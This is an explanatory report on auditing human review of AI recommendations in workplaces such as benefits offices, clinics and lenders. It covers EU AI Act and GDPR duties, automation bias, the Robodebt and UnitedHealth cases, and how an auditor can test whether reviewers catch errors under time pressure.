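# Auditing Human Oversight of AI Systems in Real Workflows under Time Pressure

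## What an AI assurance audit examines, and why human oversight needs its own test

In an AI assurance audit, someone independent of the work tests an AI system against stated criteria and reports a conclusion that others can rely on. In many workplaces, the system includes people. An AI recommends a decision on a benefit claim, a job application or a medical scan, and a reviewer checks the recommendation and either confirms it or overrides it by deciding differently. The affected person is the one whose money, treatment, liberty or opportunities depend on the final decision. The reviewer is meant to catch the software's mistakes, so an audit that tests only the software leaves out that safeguard.

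### The parts of an assurance audit

AI assurance audits are modeled on financial audits, in which an outside accountant gives investors and lenders grounds to trust a company's accounts. AI auditing is much younger, and people use the word "audit" for anything from a journalist's probing to a company's in-house tests. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) defines a narrower kind, the criterion audit, as an independent, external evaluation of whether an algorithmic system meets the requirements of a law or another standard. Such an audit has a subject, criteria, evidence, an independent auditor and a conclusion.

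The subject of the audit is the AI system and anything around it that is relevant to the standard. The auditor first sets these boundaries using a questionnaire or interview. The criteria are the written standard against which the auditor judges the evidence. Lam and colleagues want criteria that an auditor can verify or observe, that are precise enough to support an unambiguous opinion, and that are public so readers know what a pass means. "Reviewers take appropriate care" would be too vague. "Reviewers open the claimant's documents before deciding" would qualify, although meeting it would not show that opening the documents improves the decision.

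An auditor can gather evidence by direct assessment, which means running the tests, or by indirect verification, which means checking tests run by the organisation under audit, for example by watching staff redo a calculation. Lam and colleagues build their procedure on verification, partly because it is more efficient at scale and partly because auditors may be less critical of tests they ran themselves. They concede that direct assessment may guard better against rubber-stamping. If an organisation has never tested its human reviewers, there is nothing to verify, so the auditor must run a test or report that the evidence is missing.

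An independent auditor either has no contract with the organisation or, where the organisation pays the fee (the norm in finance), works under strict safeguards against conflicts of interest. A published report gives the result on each criterion, the overall outcome, the auditor's formal opinion and the level of assurance, meaning how much confidence that opinion carries.

The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) is a completed example, though it examined a ministry's processes for choosing and controlling AI tools rather than a single system. The auditors used nine criteria, which the ministry's senior managers had acknowledged were suitable. They gathered evidence by interviewing staff, reading procurement files and testing a selection of AI projects. They declared that they had complied with the accountancy profession's independence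 rules, and concluded that the ministry did not have consistently effective processes.

### What data protection and security audits leave open

Most organisations that buy an AI system already commission reviews, usually of privacy and security. A data protection audit checks whether an organisation handles personal information as privacy law requires. When the Australian privacy regulator, OAIC (2019), assessed a government department's welfare data-matching programme, it examined only two legal principles, which cover the quality and correction of personal information. In a separate assessment of the same department, OAIC (2020) examined whether it was taking reasonable steps to keep personal information secure. The quality principle is closely related to wrong outputs, but it requires only reasonable steps to keep information accurate, so an organisation can comply without anyone counting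 how often the system's outputs are wrong.

An information security audit checks whether data stay confidential, available and intact, meaning that nobody has tampered with them. Data can meet all three conditions and still be false. The audit can be based on the international standard ISO 27001. Another common form of security assurance is the System and Organization Controls (SOC) report, in which an outside auditor describes how well a vendor has designed its security processes and whether they work as intended.

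The Ontario audit contains an example of this gap. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, approved 20 vendors of AI scribes, which draft medical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. During bidding, it gave every vendor the same two simulated recordings, and medical professionals judged the resulting notes. All 20 systems made errors. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one prescribed, nine made things up, such as a finding of "no masses" that nobody had mentioned, and 17 left out key details of the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests.

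Of these 20 vendors, 11 supplied no outside security report or certificate, and five supplied no threat or privacy assessments. At least four therefore supplied both kinds of document, and their notes were faulty too. The example is imperfect because a privacy impact assessment forecasts risks and is not an audit. A full data protection audit would have examined more closely where the recordings go and who can read them, but that has little bearing on whether the note names the right drug. The scoring made matters worse because accuracy earned at most 20 of 530 points, compared with 159 for a vendor's presence in Ontario, and a bidder could score zero on accuracy and still win approval.

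Doctors had guidance to review each note but did not have to sign off that they had done so. According to JMIR, a publisher of digital health journals, physicians objected that the audit did not take into account that doctors are expected to check what the scribe writes. One of them, the emergency physician Henry Li, also pointed out that the tests dated from 2024. Both objections are fair up to a point, since a wrong drug in a draft does no harm if the doctor corrects it, and newer scribes may well do better. But the auditors did not measure how many errors doctors correct at the end of a busy clinic, and we can't infer that number from the expectation that doctors will check.

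### The further questions

An assurance audit therefore has to examine things the other two do not. One is how reliable the outputs are, which a single accuracy score cannot establish. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had one language model sort parliamentary questions by topic under eight reasonable set-ups. Accuracy ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3%, yet 24.3% of the questions received different labels depending on the set-up. Average accuracy offers little reassurance to an affected person whose case is among that quarter.

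Errors also differ in severity and in whom they affect. A wrong prescription in a note is worse than a clumsy sentence. The Auditor General of Ontario warned that AI scribes may misunderstand speakers with certain accents, and found that the purchasing agency had asked vendors to describe their controls against bias but not to provide test results. The effect on the public also depends on how many errors reviewers catch. A mediocre system may be tolerable if reviewers catch nearly all of its errors, but if they catch few, the public experiences close to the system's own error rate. Yorke analysed 37 British and EU policy documents and found that both sets include an expectation of human oversight, but a written requirement does not establish that the checks work in practice.

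### What counts as human oversight

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor an AI system and intervene where necessary, with the aim of sufficiently reducing the risks of using it for a specific task. They judge its effectiveness by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. The word "deliberate" excludes a colleague who happens to notice something odd. Oversight has to be the job of someone with training and a place in the organisation.

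The timing of that job determines what it can achieve. In review before a decision takes effect, a person sees the individual case and can stop a mistake before it reaches anyone. In live monitoring, decisions take effect automatically while a person watches the stream and can halt it, but some errors get through before the person reacts. In later sampling, someone examines a selection of finished decisions, perhaps weeks afterwards. Sampling can reveal patterns that can't be seen in any single case, such as one group losing out more often, and can lead to corrections, but only after the first refusal letters have gone out. A legal commentary on Mondaq criticises organisations for calling all of these "human review", which obscures which risk each can reduce. An auditor should establish which one is in use before testing anything.

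### Design, implementation and operating effectiveness

Auditors have long asked three questions about any safeguard: whether it would work if everyone followed it (design), whether the organisation has put it in place (implementation), and whether it works in daily use (operating effectiveness). A SOC report, for example, covers both the design of a vendor's security processes and how they work in practice. Human review of AI seldom gets the same treatment, and many organisations only promise in a policy that a person will look at the output.

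A safeguard can fail in operation even when nobody breaks a rule. An older chapter of the US government auditing standards, *General, Field Work, and Reporting Standards for Attestation Engagements*, says a deficiency in operation exists when the person performing a control lacks the authority or the qualifications to perform it effectively. Poland's job centres had that problem between 2014 and 2019. An algorithm sorted unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they got, and advisers had the formal power to change the result. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), reports that advisers had heavy workloads and too little training, and that some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

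Incentives can make a human check just as ineffective. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran on fixed rules rather than AI, spread a person's earnings from an employer evenly across the fortnights worked there, although entitlement depended on what the person earned in each fortnight. A casual worker who made 6,500 dollars over six months, nearly all of it in December, would appear to have earned 500 dollars in each fortnight. Staff were formally responsible for validating the debt notices, but many processed them without proper review, which EDPS attributes partly to targets that rewarded volume. The averaging proved inaccurate and illegal, and the government repaid around 400,000 people, according to CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal*. Yet when the national auditor, ANAO, compared the security of the department that ran the scheme with that of two other large agencies, it found only that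 department to be "cyber resilient".

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two extremes for auditing the operating effectiveness of human oversight. A checklist records that reviewers have been trained and warned about over-trusting the AI, and that a stop button exists. It is cheap, but an organisation can pass it even if its reviewers miss most errors. An empirical test has reviewers check outputs and measures whether they detect the bad ones and correctly override them. It costs far more and needs people who know how to run such studies, and its results may not carry over to another office. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, using the empirical test where the checklist leaves doubt. When reviewers work in a hurry, a checklist will probably always leave some doubt.

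### Automation bias

The main reason for the doubt is automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's wrong output without checking it enough (an error of commission) or to overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it (an error of omission). With the Ontario scribes, a doctor might approve a note that lists the wrong drug, or fail to notice that a tidy note leaves out the patient's depression. Errors of omission are probably harder to guard against, since nothing on the screen looks wrong. The EU's AI Act describes automation bias only as relying or over-relying on an output, so an auditor who copied its wording might test only for errors of commission.

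Experienced professionals are also prone to automation bias. In a 2023 experiment that EDPS describes, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI, and their accuracy fell significantly where the suggestions were wrong, whatever their level of experience. EDPS also cites aviation research which found that time pressure can make the bias worse. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most experiments on oversight use artificial checking tasks, and that researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee AI in real settings. An auditor therefore can't take a figure from these studies and has to find out how strong the bias is in the particular office, with its own caseload and managers.

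### An invented benefits office

In a hypothetical benefits office, an AI reads 1,200 claims a day and recommends granting or refusing each one. Ten reviewers, each working 6 hours a day, confirm or override every recommendation before the decision takes effect. Each reviewer handles an average of 120 claims a day.

The AI may recommend refusing someone who qualifies, which could leave a household without money for rent. It may also recommend granting a claim that the rules exclude, which costs public funds and may leave the claimant with a debt later. A reviewer who confirms a mistaken refusal because the AI recommended it commits an error of commission. A reviewer who never looks for a medical certificate because the AI did not mention that it was missing commits an error of omission.

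The invented office looks well protected on paper. Its procedure requires a person to review the AI's recommendation on every claim, and the ten reviewers are in place and have the authority to reject it. This settles much of the audit's design and implementation questions, but it doesn't show how many wrong recommendations the reviewers override at 120 claims a day, or how many correct ones they overturn.

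## Turning legal duties into criteria that can be tested

The laws on human oversight describe what reviewers should be able to do, or what kind of involvement counts as human, but they don't specify how many mistakes reviewers must catch. To judge whether the invented office's reviewers catch enough, an auditor has to work out what evidence would show that ability or involvement.

### Five abilities in the EU AI Act

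The EU's AI Act has the most detailed rules. They apply to high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, education, credit scoring and public benefits. The Act splits the duties between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. If the invented office were in the EU and had bought its AI, the vendor would be the provider and the office the deployer.

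Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider can build safeguards into the software, specify safeguards for the deployer to put in place, or do both. Either way, the safeguards must give reviewers five abilities, "as appropriate and proportionate". *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) points out that not every system will need all five in full, so an auditor who leaves one out should record why.

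Reviewers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, and to monitor it well enough to notice anomalies and unexpected performance. In the office, they might need to know that the AI reads typed payslips well but handwritten medical certificates badly. Sterz and colleagues found a gap in Article 14, which covers understanding the output but doesn't mention the input. A reviewer who can't see which documents the AI read is unlikely to notice that it missed one.

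Reviewers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. This is the hardest ability to test, because awareness is a state of mind and someone can know about the bias and still give in to it. It is easier to check whether reviewers interpret the output correctly. If the screen shows "87", the auditor can ask them what the number means.

Reviewers must be able to disregard, override or reverse an output "in any particular situation". An override button that managers forbid staff to use would not satisfy that wording. Reviewers must also be able to interrupt the system, with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state. In a benefits office, this should mean that waiting claims go to a person if staff stop the AI, rather than being refused by default.

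### Two people for biometric matches

Article 14 has one requirement that an auditor can test by counting people. It covers remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera footage with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

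A log may show two confirmations even though only one person made an independent judgement. EDPS distinguishes a sequential check, in which a second person reviews the first person's decision, from a parallel one, in which neither knows what the other decided. Suppose each person misses 20% of false matches. If their misses are independent, only 4% of false matches will get past both (0.2 × 0.2). If the second person always copies the first, 20% will. Even in a parallel check, the rate will probably fall between these two figures, because both people are looking at the same lookalike. The word "separately" in the legal duty doesn't settle whether the second person may see the first verdict, but an auditor can require the log to show that each person answered before seeing the other's answer.

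### What the deployer must do

Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. The advisers in Poland's job centres whose managers forbade overrides would have lacked the necessary authority, whatever their formal powers. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. VDE, a German technology association, also lists duties to ensure that input data are relevant and sufficiently representative, and to suspend use if risks or malfunctions arise. Some deployers must also assess the system's impact on fundamental rights before using it.

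Neither article sets a minimum time per case. The closest term is "support", which an auditor can reasonably argue includes enough time to read the file. The EDPS recommends that organisations give reviewers "appropriate and sufficient time", though it presents its paper as practical advice, not legal interpretation.

Article 4 sets a separate duty covering general knowledge of AI among staff. The 2026 amendments weakened it. Providers and deployers now have to take measures that support AI literacy, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). A training record may be good evidence of compliance with Article 4, but it is much weaker evidence that reviewers have the competence Article 26 requires.

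### Dates and unfinished standards

The oversight duties are not yet binding. They apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as decisions on public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Separate transitional rules cover systems already on the market. Until the duties apply, an auditor can report how ready an organisation is, or use Article 14 as a voluntary standard, but can't report a breach of it. Older drafts and commentaries give earlier dates, so they are worth checking against Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which marks the changes line by line.

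Having human reviewers doesn't exempt an organisation from the duties. The European Commission's draft guidelines, as summarised in Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, state that human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk. An exception covers systems that pose no significant risk, but the provider itself assesses whether its system qualifies. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) object that one version of the exception depends on "proper human review", which automation bias can undermine.

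Technical standards should eventually make the criteria more precise. A harmonised standard is one that the EU has requested and published in its Official Journal. If a high-risk system conforms to such a standard, the law presumes that the system meets the corresponding requirements. The October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have published one standard, on quality management, and are still developing the others.

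Germany's standards institute, DIN, published the draft oversight standard, prEN 18229-3, on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. The contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) includes clauses on reaction time, overload, testing for automation bias and the independence of people who check biometric matches. These are the right subjects, but DIN describes the document as primarily for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, so an auditor of a busy office may still have to write criteria for the daily work. Earlier plans placed oversight in Part 1 of the same series, and *Human oversight guideline* (2025), interim advice from Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, still refers to that version.

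ISO/IEC 42105, a separate international document, was also a draft when DIN's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) invited comments until 16 February 2026. It is guidance, and conforming to it would not by itself create the EU's legal presumption. An auditor who uses either draft should record the version, because the wording may change before publication.

### When human involvement counts

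Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, for instance where a law authorises the decision and protects the person's interests. A reviewer's involvement can take a decision outside Article 22, but only if it is more than a token gesture. Europe's data protection authorities say in their guidelines that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

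The Court of Justice of the EU went further in 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that sells lenders a score for how likely someone is to repay. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. The Court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Laux and Ruschemeier read this to mean that a decisive automated step counts as an automated decision even if a person had real power to decide otherwise. An organisation could therefore meet its oversight duties under the AI Act and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR. The case involved two separate companies, so it is debatable how far the ruling applies to an office that uses its own AI and its own reviewers. But a benefits office whose staff almost always follow the AI should take seriously the possibility that it does apply. The EDPS advises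 organisations in that position to treat the system as if it were operating autonomously.

The UK changed its version of the rule in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose relevant provisions came into force in February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", and anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The law now permits more automated decisions, provided that people can have their say, obtain human intervention and contest the result. It keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data such as health records, which would matter to an office that reads medical certificates. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, expects in its AI guidance that reviewers will weigh the recommendation actively, consider all the available input data and have the authority and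 competence to go against it.

California's privacy regulations have the definition of human involvement that is easiest to test. The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. The rules cover businesses, not government offices, and businesses already using automated decision-making technology for significant decisions must comply by 1 January 2027. An auditor could check each element by interviewing reviewers, examining which files they opened and reading their job descriptions. But a reviewer could meet this definition and still miss most of the errors. The European and British tests have the same limitation, since they establish that a person took part in the decision but not whether they did it well.

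### Four conditions for effectiveness

Sterz and colleagues try to fill that gap by working backwards from the purpose. If oversight exists to reduce risk, they argue, a reviewer is effective only with four things:

- Causal power: the reviewer can change the outcome.
- Epistemic access: the reviewer knows enough about the case, the system and the possible remedies.
- Self-control: the reviewer can choose an action and carry it out, which exhaustion or a very dull job can prevent.
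- Fitting intentions: the reviewer wants to reduce the risk.

Most of this has a counterpart in Article 14. Being able to override or stop the system gives causal power, and understanding the system and its outputs gives epistemic access. Fitting intentions have little direct equivalent, because the Act regulates what people do rather than what they want. This omission matters in practice. EDPS describes experiments by the European Commission's research centre in which 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending were no more inclined to follow an AI designed to reduce bias than one that was not. They tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness.

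Time pressure weakens two of the conditions at once. A reviewer with a few seconds can't learn enough about the case, and if the chance to override disappears quickly, the reviewer loses causal power too. Paperwork can have a similar effect. Sterz and colleagues suggest that if staff must file a report each time they override the AI, some may let a doubtful recommendation stand. An auditor should therefore count the extra steps that an override takes. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, however, and don't set a pass mark.

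EDPS turns similar ideas into a checklist for regular external audits. Auditors should examine how much reviewers rely on the AI. In Spain, for instance, police followed the recommendations of VioGén, a system that assesses domestic violence risk, in 95% of cases, although that figure alone doesn't measure how many recommendations were wrong. Auditors should also consider whether reviewers ought to form their own view before seeing the AI's, and whether they have a clear screen, manageable alerts and enough time. Finally, auditors should examine training and workplace culture, including whether managers welcome disagreement with the system.

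### Checklists and empirical tests

For most of these items, the auditor can either look for a document or measure what reviewers do. The table sets out these options for the five abilities in Article 14.

| Ability | What a checklist would accept | What a test would measure |
|---|---|---|
| Understand and monitor the system | Training record and user manual | Whether reviewers can pick out the kinds of claim the AI often gets wrong |
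| Remain aware of automation bias | Signed notice about over-reliance | Whether reviewers do worse with a wrong recommendation than with none |
| Interpret the output | Guide to the scores on the screen | Whether reviewers can explain real outputs correctly |
| Override the output | Working button and written authority | The share of wrong recommendations that reviewers override |
| Stop the system | Stop button | How long a drill takes to halt the AI and pass claims to staff |

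A checklist takes little effort to apply but doesn't measure performance, and making it longer doesn't help much. Langer and colleagues note that one could keep adding requirements, such as for reviewers' skills or maximum shift length, and still not know whether the reviewers catch errors.

Empirical tests may also need to be repeated, which would add to their already higher cost. It is unclear how often, since a software update or new staff could make an old result worthless. These tests also can't assess duties without an agreed right answer, such as fairness, which has several definitions that no system can satisfy all at once.

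In the invented office, the auditor should probably start with the checklist, because there is no point in paying for a study of how well people use the override button if the button doesn't work. If everything on the list is in order, the auditor should spend the testing budget on the ability where failure would do the most harm, which in a benefits office is likely to be overriding wrong recommendations.

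### Who answers for automation bias

When reviewers accept too many wrong recommendations, it is not obvious which organisation is responsible. Article 14 mentions automation bias only among the provider's duties, but the bias occurs in the deployer's workplace. Laux and Ruschemeier observe that this division of legal duties doesn't match the causes of the bias. The provider controls the screen design and the instructions, while the deployer controls workload, training and working conditions. They argue that Article 26, read together with Article 14, also obliges deployers to make reviewers aware of the bias, at least as far as deployers control its causes. They call this reading plausible and don't claim that it is settled law.

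They also argue that a provider must do more than put a warning in the manual, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. In practice, an auditor should record who can change each cause. If the vendor's screen hides the claimant's documents and the office sets the daily caseload, the report should address each finding to the organisation that can fix it.

Proving the bias after something has gone wrong is harder, because a single bad decision is rarely enough to show it. The reviewer might have made the same mistake without the AI. Psychologists usually establish a bias through experiments with many decisions, but re-enacting an office's work for a court case would probably cost too much. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the warnings reviewers received and the time stamps on their decisions.

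People may also disagree about the right answer. In an example from earlier research, a provider treats a hiring system as fair if the selection rate for every group is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The system picks three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's and the result fails. Picking one more woman would have made the rates equal, and a reviewer might reasonably consider the selection fair. If the reviewer accepts the result, it is hard to say whether automation bias played any part.

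An audit avoids some of these problems because it doesn't have to explain one past decision. It can use many cases whose correct answers qualified people have agreed on in advance, and measure how often reviewers get them wrong. A poor result would show that the safeguard is failing, but it would not prove that automation bias was the cause, since reviewers may not know the rules. It also would not explain why the office refused a particular claimant.

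### From a clause to a pass mark

Take the clause in Article 14 on overriding an output "in any particular situation". A busy working day is such a situation, and a reviewer who has no time to discover that a recommendation is wrong can't meaningfully decide to override it. For the invented benefits office, the auditor could turn the clause into this criterion:

> While handling their normal load of 120 claims in a six-hour day, reviewers override at least 90% of wrong recommendations and no more than 2% of correct ones. The evidence is the office's decision log for a set of test claims, compared with reference decisions by two qualified caseworkers who have not seen the AI's output.

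The 90% minimum detection rate doesn't come from the Act. It allows up to ten of every 100 wrong recommendations to take effect, so the office and the auditor have to justify it by the harm those errors would do. They might well set a higher minimum for wrongful refusals than for wrongful grants.

The time condition limits reviewers to an average of three minutes per claim. With 15 minutes, the same people might catch nearly every error, but that wouldn't show how many they catch at the pace they actually work.

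Without the 2% limit, reviewers could pass by overriding every recommendation. Gaube and colleagues describe the most demanding form of oversight as correcting the AI's errors while trusting it where it works well, so that people don't add new risks. At 1,200 claims a day, the 2% limit could still allow up to 24 correct recommendations to be overturned daily.

Naming the evidence prevents the office from offering a training certificate instead. The log records what reviewers did, and the reference decisions establish what they should have done. Some test claims would need seeded errors, since ordinary work may not contain enough known mistakes. The office and the auditor should agree on all of this before anyone sees a result. Langer and colleagues warn that, in hindsight, an organisation can defend almost any arrangement as the best possible one.

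## Mapping the workflow and measuring the time reviewers have

The invented office's criterion applies to reviewers who handle 120 claims in a six-hour day. Before testing anyone against it, the auditor must find out whether the office works that way. Procedures and staffing plans rarely mention phone calls that interrupt reviews or weekend backlogs. The auditor learns about these by following a claim through the office, watching reviewers and talking to them in private.

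### Following one claim from input to effect

Fieldwork starts with a walkthrough, in which the auditor picks a finished claim and traces it from its arrival to the payment or refusal letter. At each step, the person who did the work shows the auditor the screen they used, because people asked to describe a process tend to give the official version and leave out the workarounds. A single claim shows only the usual route, so it is worth tracing a few awkward ones too, such as one with a missing document and one where the reviewer overrode the AI.

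From this the auditor can list who sees what, in which order, and who may stop the claim. For the invented office, the list might look like this:

| Step | Who acts | What they see | Who may stop the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim arrives | Intake clerk | Form and all documents | Clerk, if the form is incomplete |
| AI makes a recommendation | Nobody | Nothing | Nobody |
| Review | Reviewer | Recommendation first, documents two clicks away | Reviewer |
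| Evening run of letters and payments | Duty manager | Number of decisions | Duty manager, until the run starts |
| Appeal | Appeals officer | Whole file | Nobody, since the decision has taken effect |

The clerk who has handled every document has no say in the decision, and the reviewer who makes it sees the AI's answer before any of the evidence. The evening run is a deadline for everyone, because a later override can only correct a refusal that is already on its way to the claimant.

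A list like this for Australia's Robodebt scheme would have shown that the main check had moved outside the department. Compliance officers used to contact the benefit recipient, examine the file and use legal powers to get information from employers, according to an extract from the royal commission's report that Self-Employed Australia reposted. Another extract, *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), records that they reviewed about 20,000 files a year by hand.

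The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes what replaced this. When a person's averaged earnings were higher than the earnings they had reported, the department invited them to disprove the discrepancy and demanded repayment if they couldn't. This made the affected person the reviewer, sometimes for income dating back to 2010–11. By late 2016 the scheme was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ's *crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings*. Checking that many in the old way would have taken roughly fifty times the staff, though a notice is not the same as a reviewed file.

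### Which cases reach someone with the power to decide

In the invented office, every claim goes to a reviewer. Many organisations send only some cases to a person, so the auditor has to find out what happens to the rest. *Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025) examines this division of work in consumer lending. The same team's summary, HIIG's *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), describes banks that sort applications with a traffic-light system. Green means approval, red means rejection, and yellow applications go to a risk analyst, who reviews the finances and makes the final decision.

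The analyst therefore has real discretion, but mostly over applications that the system has marked as doubtful. An application that the system wrongly marks red may never reach an analyst. Front-desk staff meet the customer and can see the credit score, but they have no authority over clear-cut results. One adviser told the researchers about parents on parental leave, whom he would never have expected to get a mortgage. A caseworker told him to process the application manually. It worked out because the adviser happened to ask, which is an unreliable way to catch errors. An auditor of such a bank should count how many red applications reach an analyst and find out who sends them there.

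Züger and colleagues call this kind of work a special case handling role. What people can do in this role depends on conditions outside the bank's control, such as staff shortages and the law, and on the bank's commercial goals. It also depends on how employees understand their job, whether they have met the customer, and whether important information is easy to find on the screen. Some employees didn't know whether their system used AI or fixed rules, which makes it hard to judge when to doubt it. Most of the systems used fixed rules, so the findings may not fully apply to AI.

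The researchers identified these influences through interviews, which can't establish how much each one matters. But a separate study of Polish job centres, *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025), reached a similar view. Earlier research had concentrated on the mental limits that lead people to over-rely on automated systems. The study found that policy, the organisation, professional norms and the technology also shape how well frontline staff can oversee these systems.

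HIIG also reports that no individual or institution had a complete overview of the lending process. An auditor who asks one manager to draw the workflow will probably get only the part that manager knows.

### Watching reviewers at work

Next, the auditor sits with reviewers while they work, on an ordinary day and on one of the busiest. The auditor should choose the days from past records of daily claim counts, since a manager may suggest a quiet week out of courtesy. For each claim, the auditor notes which documents the reviewer opens and in what order, any interruptions, and what the reviewer does when unsure. The auditor should pay particular attention to the last hour before the evening run.

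The auditor then compares these notes with the written procedure. Suppose the invented office's procedure says that reviewers read every medical certificate, but on busy days they read only those the AI has flagged. That shortcut removes the protection against errors of omission when the office is under most strain. Other shortcuts do little harm, such as skipping an identity check that the clerk has already done. The auditor should ask why people depart from the procedure before calling the departure a failure, because sometimes the procedure is out of date.

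People behave differently when someone is watching, which researchers often call the Hawthorne effect. A reviewer observed by an auditor may open documents they would normally skip, which makes the checking look better than it usually is. Others may hurry if they think the auditor is there to measure productivity.

An auditor can reduce the effect but not eliminate it. Before starting, the auditor can explain that the audit concerns the workflow and that managers won't receive notes on individuals. Staying for several days also helps, because keeping up a performance is tiring and the auditor can leave the first sessions out of the results. The best protection is to compare the observations with records from before anyone knew about the audit. If reviewers in the invented office opened the documents for 90% of claims while the auditor watched, but for only 40% in the month before the announcement,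 the lower figure is the better guide to normal practice. Watching in secret would avoid the problem, but it may be unlawful and would destroy the trust the interviews depend on.

### Asking about targets and overrides

The auditor needs confidential, one-on-one interviews to learn why a reviewer lets a doubtful recommendation stand, because observation doesn't explain this. The auditor should choose the interviewees from the staff list. In a team of ten, even a remark about childcare can identify someone, so the report should combine answers and avoid distinctive quotations. People who have left are also worth finding. Macdonald (2023), in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*, describes public servants who felt silenced when they raised concerns about Robodebt, some of whom left the public service.

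Questions about actual events work better than questions about attitudes. Reviewers asked "Do you feel free to override?" may say yes out of loyalty, but "What happened the last time you overrode the AI?" is harder to answer with a stock phrase. The auditor should also ask which numbers managers bring up in meetings, and whether the reviewer has ever confirmed a recommendation they thought was wrong. EDPS notes that reviewers may hold back from overriding because they fear the consequences if the system later turns out to have been right. That fear is rational where a mistaken override is traced to one reviewer while a mistaken confirmation doesn't stand out from everyone else's work. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Nicolas Spatola, 2026) argues that productivity targets and a shortage of time can similarly turn scrutiny into routine acceptance.

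A target can remove a reviewer's discretion without mentioning overrides. The American insurer UnitedHealth owns naviHealth, whose nH Predict tool estimates how long a patient will need care. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* recounts a report by the news outlet STAT that, according to internal documents, managers set clinical employees a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the goal applied to each patient, an employee who thought someone needed one more day would miss it. If it applied to an employee's average, they could extend one patient's stay only by shortening another's.

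The company disputes this account. A spokesperson said that the tool is a guide for providers and families and that coverage decisions follow the official criteria and the terms of the member's plan, according to Becker's in *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. The families of two patients who had died sued in 2023, alleging wrongful denials of care. In February 2025 the court dismissed several of their claims but let those for breach of contract and breach of good faith continue, Becker's reported in *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward*.

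The parties are still gathering evidence. In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over internal records, including any on whether the company designed the tool to override doctors' judgement, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. In August the company asked to add a new defence against the claim that members had overpaid for their insurance. The families objected in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that it had waited too long. Under the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the families have until 31 December 2026 to seek class-action status, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. Until a court rules, the 1% goal remains a claim in a press report about internal documents. An auditor inside a company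 could settle such a question much faster by asking for the performance targets and appraisal forms.

Auditors need to check managers' accounts against documents and what frontline staff say. Australia's ombudsman investigated Robodebt and concluded in April 2017 that the scheme was operating consistently with the law. In 2019 the Solicitor-General advised that parts of the averaging process were not consistent with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found in 2026 that one official had intentionally misled the ombudsman during that investigation, and that another had misled colleagues while they were preparing the proposal for Cabinet. It made these findings on the balance of probabilities and judged that there wasn't enough admissible evidence to prosecute.

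Junior staff had little chance to correct the record. According to SBS, an official inquiry found that the department's culture did not encourage critical discussion of the scheme and that people often saw criticism as delay. The *Report* of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended genuine consultation with frontline staff and a process for managers to review and answer their feedback. An auditor can test for such a process by asking to see the last ten concerns reviewers raised and what managers did about each.

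### The capacity calculation

Once the auditor knows what a proper check involves, they can calculate whether reviewers have time for it. In the hypothetical office, the ten reviewers have a combined 3,600 minutes a day for 1,200 claims, or three minutes per claim.

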